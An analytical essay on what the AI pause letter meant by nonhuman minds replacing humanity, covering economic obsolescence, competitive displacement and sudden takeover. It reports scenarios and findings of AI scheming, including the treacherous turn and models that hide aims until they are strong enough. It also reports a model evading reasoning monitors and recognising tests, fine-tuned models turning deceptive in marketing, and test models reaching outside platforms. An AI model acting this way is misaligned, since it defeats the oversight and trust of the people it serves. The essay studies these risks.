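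The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, takes a position between the two. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which doesn't. In his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some of the supplementary work to people.

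Their wages end up no higher than the value of the computing power that it would take to replace them. Restrepo finds that this is still more, on average, than people earned before. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero, because that share can be no larger than:

human computing power ÷ (machine computing power + human computing power)

Restrepo measures people by the computing power needed to do their work. If there are 4 billion workers and replacing each one takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, replacing them all takes 4 × 10²⁵. Workers could then receive at most about 29 percent of income when the world's machines reach 10²⁶ FLOP per second, and at most about 0.4 percent when they reach 10²⁸.

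In that second case, output would fall by at most about 0.4 percent if every worker on Earth stopped work, which bears on Tegmark's point about strikes. People could earn more than ever and still have almost no bargaining power.

In *Discussion*, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's model also requires that workers be paid what their work is worth, but owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to pay them less. Thompson and colleagues think, however, that the change could take a long time. They cite research on computer vision, the technology that lets machines interpret images, which found that people would remain the cheaper choice for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

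Smith and Barnett therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think wages depend on whether people and AI compete for the same scarce resources, but they differ over how long computing power will stay scarcer than energy and land, and over how far governments would step in. Comparative advantage is a good reply to the claim that there will be no jobs, but a poor one to the warning of gradual obsolescence, because people in Restrepo's economy could keep their jobs and still not be needed.

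### What the labour market shows so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already displacing workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University. Using records from ADP, a large American payroll company, they found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. These are jobs in which AI could do much of the work, such as programming and customer service. Older workers in the same jobs saw no similar fall. In an August 2026 update, the researchers reported that the young workers' employment was 19 percent below that of their peers.

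The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and that finding is as important as the 19 percent gap. The gap compares some young workers with others, so it does not mean that 19 percent of the jobs have disappeared. It may also have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates discouraged hiring in some of the same occupations.

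A Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025), found no such effect. It surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. Both studies can be right, because they cover different countries and years, and the models have improved a great deal since the Danish surveys of 2023 and 2024.

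Neither study tests the gradual reading, which concerns people in general rather than one age group or occupation. New machines have often made a particular trade harder to enter, and workers have found other trades. Labour's share of national income would be a better indicator, because Kulveit and colleagues and Restrepo all expect it to fall towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for more than a century. They also want researchers to track AI's share of national income and how many major company decisions AI mostly makes. A long fall in labour's share while the economy grew would be much stronger evidence for their argument than a shortage of jobs for graduates.

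### People own capital, vote and make laws

Unlike horses, people own property, including the companies that build AI. If wages fell to nothing, people could live on profits, and their spending would still guide what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable, but argue that they might still lose power. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument about England's landed aristocracy, which held most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

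That example shows that old wealth gives less protection when new wealth grows much faster. It concerns one group of people losing out to another, though, so it doesn't show that owners would lose out to machines. A more immediate problem is that most people own few shares or none, so capital could protect humanity's overall influence while leaving most individuals with very little.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. It adds that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that governments can redistribute them. People do have these powers now, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have respected the vote partly because they needed the voters, so it may not keep its force once they don't. Norway suggests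 that strong institutions can outlast that need for some time at least, but a few decades of oil money in one small country cannot settle whether they would outlast the end of nearly all human work.

Regulation could slow this process too, for example by requiring a person to approve important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues include such rules in their proposals but expect most to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that restrict AI may fall behind others.

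Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people are strangely passive in these accounts. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the process could speed itself up but almost none in which it could provoke a reaction that slowed it. Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide loss of power less likely.

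Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues think a government with good enough AI could detect and stop unrest before it had any effect, though Jedlička complains that they deal with open conflict only in passing. His objection is strong against any claim that people will drift into irrelevance without noticing, but weaker against the claim that they could become irrelevant. Strikes and riots have the most force while employers and governments still need the people involved, so resistance would have to succeed early.

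Delegation can be mistaken for disempowerment. People hand decisions to doctors, pilots and pension funds all the time, and they can still change the goals and the rules, or dismiss whoever is in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way to get it back. By that test, a company that lets AI choose its suppliers has given up very little. A country would be disempowered if it could no longer switch off the systems that run its food supply, taxes and police, even if its people were numerous and rich.

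### How well this fits the letter

The gradual reading takes "obsolete" literally and makes good sense of "eventually". It also lets the question about nonhuman minds follow naturally from the one before it, which asks whether we should automate away all the jobs, because once the jobs are gone, the next question is what becomes of the people. The letter's demand for well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause, "especially to democracy", also fits this reading.

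"Outnumber" fits fairly well, because in the wage example the person's pay collapses when AI labour becomes abundant. "Outsmart" fits less well, because a machine that makes a 2-dollar repair only has to be cheap and good enough. "Replace" fits if it means taking over people's roles. If it means that humanity disappears, the gradual reading also depends on absolute disempowerment, and the case for that is weaker.

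On this reading, the word "minds" adds almost nothing, because companies could make people obsolete with software that did their work even if nobody would call it a mind. The letter's main demand also fits this reading poorly, since a pause in training would not have stopped companies from replacing staff with existing models.

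## Competitive displacement, in which those who hand over to AI win

Suppose two supermarket chains compete in the same towns. At one, managers approve every price change and order. At the other, an AI system sets prices and places orders around the clock, and managers look at the results once a quarter. If the automated chain sells more cheaply, the cautious one has to copy it or lose its customers. This would happen even if neither chain's software sought power and every manager would have preferred the old arrangement.

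Competitive displacement is this story repeated across the economy, and among governments and armies. Whoever keeps people in charge loses to a rival, and this can happen while people are still useful. The managers at the cautious chain might catch real mistakes, and the chain would still shrink if catching them took too long. The result can look the same as gradual obsolescence, in which people lose influence because nobody needs them, as in Tegmark's example of the horses. But gradual obsolescence doesn't require competition, and could happen even with a single giant company and no rivals.

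Obsolescence and competitive displacement also have different remedies. A country could soften obsolescence on its own, for example by sharing out the profits of automation. But a country that keeps people in charge while its rivals do not is in the same position as the cautious chain, so it needs an agreement with those rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats rivalry as one pressure among several, whereas in this reading it is the whole mechanism.

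### The selection argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which came out in the same month as the letter, gives the fullest version of the argument. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve much as living things do, and that the ones that spread furthest will be bad for us. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the letter cites an earlier paper he co-wrote.

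Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the American biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: members of a population must differ from one another, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so Hendrycks also applies them to ideas, car designs and web browsers.

AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules, so they vary. Developers reuse the code, data and methods of older models, so new models resemble old ones. Some systems sell better than others, and competitors imitate the ones that sell well.

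Hendrycks backs this up with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait becomes more or less common. When copies are exact, it reduces to:

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and copying rate ÷ average copying rate

Suppose that half of AI agents ask a person before they spend money and half do not. In each round, companies make one copy of each agent that asks and an average of 1.2 copies of each agent that doesn't. The covariance between asking and the copying rate is −0.05. Dividing it by the average copying rate, 1.1, shows that the share of agents that ask falls by about 4.5 percentage points in the first round, from 50 to 45.5 percent. After ten rounds it is about 14 percent, although nobody decided that agents should stop asking.

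The next premise is that harmful traits spread fastest. Hendrycks calls a trait "selfish" if it helps an AI system to spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught, the competitor's agent has more options and will sometimes make more money. Similarly, a system that a company cannot easily switch off will outlast one that it can. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and gives the example of AI that helps people build smarter AI that they understand less well.

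Companies then make matters worse by delegating more. Hendrycks expects them to check an AI system's work carefully at first, then relax after months without a mistake. Later, he expects them to give it vague goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire, because competitors who do so move faster.

Hendrycks's last premise is that AI systems will have no reason to treat us well. Animals often help one another, but mainly when they expect a favour in return or share genes. People will have little to offer machines that are better at everything, and the machines will resemble each other far more than they resemble us. He accepts that very intelligent machines might reason their way to morality, but he thinks it would be folly to bet on this, since it requires that moral truths exist, that they are good for humans and that the machines act on them. He concludes that people could become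 "a displaced, second-class species".

The three conditions are the part of the argument that is hardest to dispute, but also the least informative. Hendrycks points out that they also hold for musical genres and legal systems, which people don't fear. He answers that AI agents can act on their own and might one day do without us. But the conditions show only that selection will happen, not how strong it will be or which traits will spread. Hendrycks says the strength depends on how fast AI systems change, how many different ones there are and how hard their makers compete.

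It is harder to establish which traits competition will favor. Hendrycks includes usefulness among the traits that help an AI system spread. In his browser example, Internet Explorer lost to Chrome because it was slow and insecure, even though Microsoft had pushed it on customers. Competition removed the worse product because users could see that it was worse. The argument is therefore strongest where buyers cannot see a product's faults or where the harm falls on other people.

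*Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, supports this part of the warning. El and Zou trained language models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent, even though the models had been told to stay truthful. The customers were simulated too, so the effect in a real market could be quite different in size.

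The other experiment, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, tested delegation by paying people according to the number they reported after rolling a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, anywhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent stayed honest. This closely fits Hendrycks's prediction about vague goals, although cheating at dice for small sums is very different from running a company.

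### Multipolar failure

The AI researcher Andrew Critch reached a similar conclusion without using evolution in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), two years before the letter. A "multipolar" world has several powerful actors rather than one dominant one. In a multipolar failure, humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is to blame.

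Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. He calls such a process "robust" because it continues despite interference, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't matter who does which part.

In Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that it replaces the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, and in time they can operate without any outside supplier. Critch calls this network the "production web". People benefit from it for years because it sells them goods at very low prices, which also makes it hard to prove in court that it has harmed anyone. Regulators and boards of directors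 gradually lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on the web too heavily to shut it down, and it slowly uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch then retells the story with the details changed. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the original, companies stopped using them. He thinks every version ends the same way because the competitive pressure to produce is the same. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the concept, wrote under the username tkgilbert that in such cases you can learn more from the structure of a market than from the behaviour of any one firm. That structure includes whether the market has monopolies, unions or regulators that firms can capture.

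If this is right, making one AI system safe or closing one reckless company would achieve little, because another would take its place. Critch wants developers to give AI systems strong preferences against harming people, but he also wants governments and companies to reduce the competitive pressure.

He tells these stories to illustrate a process, not to forecast. The early steps follow the usual pattern of business history, with better software. The later ones are more doubtful, especially the one where human-owned companies start to use up what people need to live.

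### Moloch

Tegmark uses the name Moloch for competitive pressure that no participant chose. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg used the name in his 1956 poem "Howl" for the forces that crush people in modern society. In 2014 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander borrowed it for "Meditations on Moloch", an essay about systems that everyone hates but helps sustain.

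Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, point out that the letter never mentions Moloch. But on Lex Fridman's podcast, Tegmark blamed Moloch for the speed of AI development. In September he told The Guardian (2023) that many executives had privately wanted a pause but were stuck in a "race to the bottom", so that "no company can pause alone". Several other signatories also blamed competition.

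People can end up with something none of them wants. Suppose that two laboratories each value a joint pause at 3 points and a joint race at 2. A laboratory that races while the other pauses gets 4, and the one that pauses gets 1. Whatever its rival does, each laboratory gains a point by racing. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred to pause and get 3.

If racing alone were worth only 2.5 points, perhaps because the executives were frightened of what they might build, each laboratory would pause once it was sure that the other had paused too. The only obstacle would be mistrust, which inspections could overcome. With the original numbers, inspections would not be enough, and somebody would have to punish the laboratory that raced.

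Tegmark's account of his private conversations is consistent with laboratories that would pause if they trusted their rivals to do the same, and with laboratories that would still want to race, since executives in either case would say they wanted a pause. The letter's proposals address both cases. A verifiable pause would solve the trust problem, and a government moratorium could hold back a laboratory that still wanted to race.

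### Fifteen years or five hundred

Simple arithmetic shows how long competitive displacement might take. Suppose that AI-run firms produce 1 percent of a country's output and grow by 20 percent a year, while human-run firms produce the other 99 percent and grow by 10 percent. The AI-run firms catch up after t years, when:

(1.20 ÷ 1.10)ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.20 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 53

The answer depends heavily on how fast the AI-run firms grow:

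| Yearly growth of AI-run firms | Their share of output after 10 years | Years until they match human-run firms |
|---|---|---|
| 11 percent | 1.1 percent | about 500 |
| 20 percent | 2.4 percent | 53 |
| 50 percent | 18 percent | 15 |

The letter's word "eventually" covers all three rows. A reader could accept the whole selection argument and still think it concerns people born in the 2500s. The argument shows which side wins, but the timing depends on how much a firm gains by handing over to AI, which Hendrycks and Critch don't estimate.

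Slow displacement would also be easy to miss. In the 53-year case, AI-run firms still produce only about 9 percent of output in year 26. Human-run firms would look successful for decades because they keep growing throughout, and they produce about 150 times their initial output by the time AI-run firms catch up.

The example leaves out imitation, which would speed up displacement. If 5 percent of human-run output switched to AI management each year, the 53 years would shrink to less than ten. Hendrycks and Critch both expect firms to copy their successful rivals, so the shorter figure is closer to what they describe. Most of the displacement would then come from human-run firms switching to AI management, and few would need to go bankrupt.

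### Breeding, law and ownership

People choose which AI systems to build and sell, so the process may be more like dog breeding, which turned wolves into family pets, than evolution in the wild. Hendrycks replies that the people choosing are themselves competing, and that a developer who selects the AI that will keep the company ahead of its rivals is still carrying out natural selection. Even if one developer selects for safety, others may not, and once businesses depend on a system it may be too late to change it.

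The argument from competition is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human choice settles the matter, but it doesn't show that the choices will be bad. Dog breeders competed too, and their dogs became tame because buyers wanted tame dogs and could tell which ones bit. Whether AI goes the same way depends on what buyers can check. Anthropic's staff already leave most monitoring of their agents to other machines, which suggests that people see less of the work as the number of agents grows. But Anthropic could pay for more checking if it or its customers thought it worthwhile.

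Laws can also hold competitors back, and Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, since deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over about twenty years. But as with gradual obsolescence, strict countries may fall behind. In one of Critch's stories, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, and the others have to relax theirs or lose importance.

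The table helps show when this is a serious problem. If keeping people in charge slows a country's growth by one percentage point, it has centuries to persuade the others, and it might reasonably accept the slower growth forever. If it slows growth by 40 points, the country has about fifteen years. Laws that keep people in charge will therefore come under the most pressure where handing over to AI would add the most growth.

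The pressure to hand control to AI is hardest to resist in war. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of their weapons if they give them more autonomy, but are certain to be defeated if they don't. Many would take the risk. If both sides do, and the risks are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one side loses control. Even so, governments have agreed to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Hendrycks cites those treaties as a reason for hope.

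The most damaging objection is that if the software in AI-run firms does what the owners want, the profits still go to people. The losers, as with gradual obsolescence, are those who own few shares or none. That might be terrible, but it would be an old kind of injustice, in which some people gain power over others, and the "us" in the letter's question would mean only some people.

Critch's production web is open to this objection. He writes that the companies' real objectives are hidden in large networks of numbers tuned to make a business productive. In other words, the companies run on misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. If the software had served the shareholders' interests, it would presumably have warned them that the oxygen was running out.

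Competition could still weaken the owners' control over software that always follows instructions. A board might meet its AI chief executive every week at first, then find that the meetings slow the company down and cut them to once a month, then once a year. Every board might wish the others would stop, as Tegmark says the laboratories do. After enough of these decisions, the owners would have a legal right to control a company they no longer understood.

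Competitive displacement supports part of the argument, because it explains how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it, and why company owners might not notice in time. It doesn't explain why the companies would then harm their owners. That would still require either misaligned AI or a very long run of unlucky decisions.

### The race in the letter

The letter describes an "out-of-control race" and later a "dangerous race" to ever larger models. These phrases come closer than any others in the letter to naming a mechanism by which AI might replace us. The letter also calls for the pause to include "all key actors", which makes sense if any laboratory that stops alone will lose.

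The race the letter describes is between the laboratories that build AI. In competitive displacement, those who use AI compete too, including supermarkets, banks and armies. A race between laboratories explains why nobody stops building nonhuman minds, but not how those minds would replace us. It could just as easily end in a sudden takeover by one badly tested system. As in the gradual reading, a pause in training would have left users free to hand over to existing models.

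The letter's four verbs fit this reading well, with some adjustment. AI-run firms outnumber human-run ones by growing and being imitated, and they outsmart them commercially. Human managers become obsolete because they are slow, even if they are still good at their jobs. "Replace" fits best, since the reading is about one competitor replacing another, but here it is firms and officials who are replaced. The human species survives unless Critch's last steps also happen.

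The Future of Life Institute later linked the AI race to the replacement of humans. Its summary of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, dated 24 March 2026, begins with companies that "race to deploy AI" and warns of a future in which they "replace humans in ever more roles". This is close to competitive displacement, and the race is now to deploy AI as well as to build it. But a broad coalition made the declaration three years after the letter, so it is only weak evidence of what the letter's drafters had in mind.

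## Sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize power

A sudden takeover involves a fight that people lose, whereas the previous two readings don't require anyone to attack. Many readers took the pause letter this way. Critics accused FLI of worrying about an imagined apocalypse instead of present harms, while some supporters thought the letter made the danger sound too mild. Tegmark's remarks to Albergotti about machines taking control gave both groups some reason for this reading.

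### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the letter cites. It starts from a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states that intelligent systems can improve themselves, or people can use the systems to improve them, and that each gain helps to produce the next.

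Feedback doesn't necessarily lead to runaway growth. Suppose the first new generation of a system takes a year to build. If each later generation takes 20 percent less time than the one before, ten generations take about four and a half years. If each takes 10 percent longer, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, ten take about sixteen years. Bostrom's argument depends on development speeding up at least as fast as in the first case.

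The next step is what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for one system to dominate the world. According to a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), a lead of some months could be enough for the system to stop every rival from catching up. This sounds short, but what a lead is worth depends on how fast everyone is moving:

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

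If AI abilities double every year, a developer six months ahead of its rival has systems about 1.4 times as capable. If they double every month, the same six-month lead makes its systems 64 times as capable. Nobody has a unit for general capability, so these numbers only illustrate how faster progress widens the gap.

*Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group, lists hacking, manipulating people, strategy, inventing technology, making money and amplifying its own intelligence as ways a system could use such a lead. Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, which is a far higher bar than beating a skilled person at a programming task.

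The last step explains why people wouldn't notice in time. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but less often as the software improves. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment and release it because it behaves well. Once it is strong enough, it strikes, which he calls the "treacherous turn".

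The reasoning is that a weak system with aims its makers would reject does best by cooperating, because they can still switch it off. If so, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that its makers would accept its aims. A researcher might think there is a 10 percent chance that a system is hiding its aims. If a system hiding its aims would pass the tests nine times out of ten and an honest one would always pass, the researcher should still put the chance at about 9 percent after a pass.

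The system need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives good answers and earns money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

A treacherous turn requires an AI system to know something about its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists among the preconditions for takeover that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use. Tests have begun to show something similar. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026 and quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.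 In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model can recognise a test without having any aim to hide, so this ability is only one part of a treacherous turn.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy and which the letter cites, breaks the worry into steps and estimates the probability of each. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.

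Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The last column multiplies them together.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
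| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Most disagreement is likely to be about the third and fifth premises, which he gave the lowest odds. A reader who put both at 80 percent and kept his other odds would get about 20 percent overall.

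He cautions that the numbers are rough. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He also notes that splitting an argument into many premises can make the total artificially low, because people rarely give any single premise a very high probability. He suspects that talking mostly to people who worry about AI has biased him in the other direction.

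The third premise raises the question of why anybody would use a dangerous system. Carlsmith compares such systems to engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, who will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gives them food and entertainment. Even people who suspected that the chimpanzees might seize power would find it hard to turn down a vaccine during a pandemic, and those who refused such help would lose to those who accepted it. Competitive pressure therefore matters in his argument too, but his systems seek power, while those in Hendrycks's selection argument need not intend anything.

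An AI takeover does not have to be sudden. Carlsmith lists four separate possibilities: that AI progress is fast, that it breaks with past trends, that one developer pulls far ahead, and that AI improves itself. His argument assumes none of them. It also doesn't require a single AI ruler, just as humans have chimpanzees at their mercy although no one person rules the world. AI systems might even gain most of their power peacefully, by selling things that people want.

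### Yudkowsky's reply to the letter

On 29 March 2023, the day the letter appeared, *Time* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Yudkowsky (2023) called the pause better than nothing and praised those who had signed the letter, but he hadn't signed it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

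Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter was wrong to worry about "human-competitive" AI. He worried instead about the point at which AI becomes smarter than people, which a laboratory might pass without noticing. He thought that if someone built such a system under anything like current conditions, the most likely result would be that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The AI would have goals unrelated to people and a use for the atoms they are made of, even though it wouldn't hate them. His argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious.

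Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people and starts out confined to computers. It doesn't stay there, because some laboratories will make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. The AI could use these laboratories to build artificial life, or go straight to molecular manufacturing. Every person and all other biological life would die soon afterwards.

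Unlike the letter, this scenario describes a mechanism, but it depends almost entirely on the emailed DNA. Yudkowsky compares people fighting a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. But both sides in chess start with the same pieces, and Stockfish can lose to a strong human player if it starts without its queen. A newly built AI would start without factories, laboratories or soldiers, and would have to win with what it could order or steal and what it could persuade people to do. He also compares the contest to the 11th century fighting the 21st, but a modern army would arrive with its weapons already made.

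He has a better argument that the letter's six months is too short. In most fields, engineers learn from failures, but people who build a hostile superhuman AI don't get a second attempt. It took more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the models of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, or about thirty years, which is sixty times the length of the letter's pause.

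He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted large clusters of AI chips shut down, every chip tracked, and a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. He said that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

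On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter on the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that its plan makes sense for somebody who is 99 percent sure of doom, but is "absolutely insane" for anybody who puts the chance below 20 percent, as the commenter thought most experts did. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war, though neither country had nuclear weapons. A third sent the essay to four friends who didn't work on AI. One of them found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but still favoured drastically slowing development.

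### Which of the letter's words allow a takeover

Of the letter's four verbs, "outsmart" fits a takeover best, because seizing power from people who resist means outmaneuvering them. "Outnumber" fits less well because Bostrom's argument needs only one system, although Carlsmith's allows many, and a single system could run many copies of itself. "Obsolete" isn't needed, since AI systems could seize power without first making people obsolete, and Yudkowsky's scenario has no stage in which people lose their jobs.

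"Eventually" refers to when something happens, not how long it takes, so the word doesn't rule out a sudden takeover. A takeover could be decades away and still take only a week. "Replace us" and "loss of control of our civilization" could also describe a takeover, though they fit the other readings equally well.

The letter's drafters knew the scenario. Their first note lists twelve works, and four of them, Bostrom's book, Carlsmith's report, Russell's *Human Compatible* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, discuss AI that escapes human control. But the Future of Life Institute attached that note to the claim that AI can pose "profound risks", not to the question about nonhuman minds. The note also lists a paper on the dangers of large language models that is mostly about bias and environmental costs, and another on how such models might affect jobs. The sources are therefore consistent with a takeover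 but don't single it out.

The letter's main demand, a pause in training, fits this reading better than the other two because it would at least delay a new system capable of taking over. The letter's complaint about "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear without anyone planning them, also makes most sense if a new model could be dangerous in ways no one expected.

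A six-month pause fits badly with a warning of sudden takeover, as Yudkowsky complained, unless the drafters meant it as a start. FLI has since moved somewhat closer to his position. Its Statement on Superintelligence, dated 22 September 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. The proposed ban has no end date, but it is narrower than the one he wants and could be lifted if those conditions were met. Like the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the statement came too late to be good evidence of what the drafters meant.

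### Chips, experiments and factories

An AI system would need more than fast thinking to take over. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, points out that a system trained with enormous computing power might need even more to improve itself, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Some science needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which other people may notice. A system that beats the best individual experts may still lose to the best organisations, which will have AI of their own.

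A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much such bottlenecks matter. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, and AI does the rest k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

At the 50-fold thinking speed that AI 2027 projects, research goes only about 4.6 times as fast if 20 percent of the work has to wait for experiments, and about 14 times as fast if 5 percent does.

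The share of work held up by these bottlenecks can shrink, though. An AI might design experiments that need fewer chips, or run more of them in simulation. It could rent or steal computing power instead of building factories, and pay or persuade people to do what it can't do itself. As companies automate laboratories, power grids and weapons, it would need fewer people. And an AI that hides its aims can spend years earning money and trust by doing useful work. The bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection to Yudkowsky's version, in which everyone dies soon after somebody builds the system, but a much weaker one to Carlsmith's.

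A slower takeover gives people time to react. Carlsmith expects early systems to misbehave clumsily enough for people to catch them. He calls such cases "warning shots" but doubts they would be enough. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect, and a more capable system will make fewer visible mistakes. Some developers will also carry on despite the warnings, much as emissions are still a problem although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

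People do sometimes stop developing a technology. Carlsmith mentions human cloning, which the letter also cites as one that society has paused. In 2026, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems after test versions of its models got into outside online platforms, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is the sort of correction Carlsmith hopes for, though it came from a company that could still switch its models off.

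### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Bostrom's version depends on feedback, which nobody had measured until recently. *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes how far companies have got. AI agents write code, repair research software and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI uses the term recursive self-improvement only for a process that needs no people, and notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

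The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, through METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon tests. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and accepted that the risk from automated research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field helped persuade it.

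METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, reports METR's finding that, as of October, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI and ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

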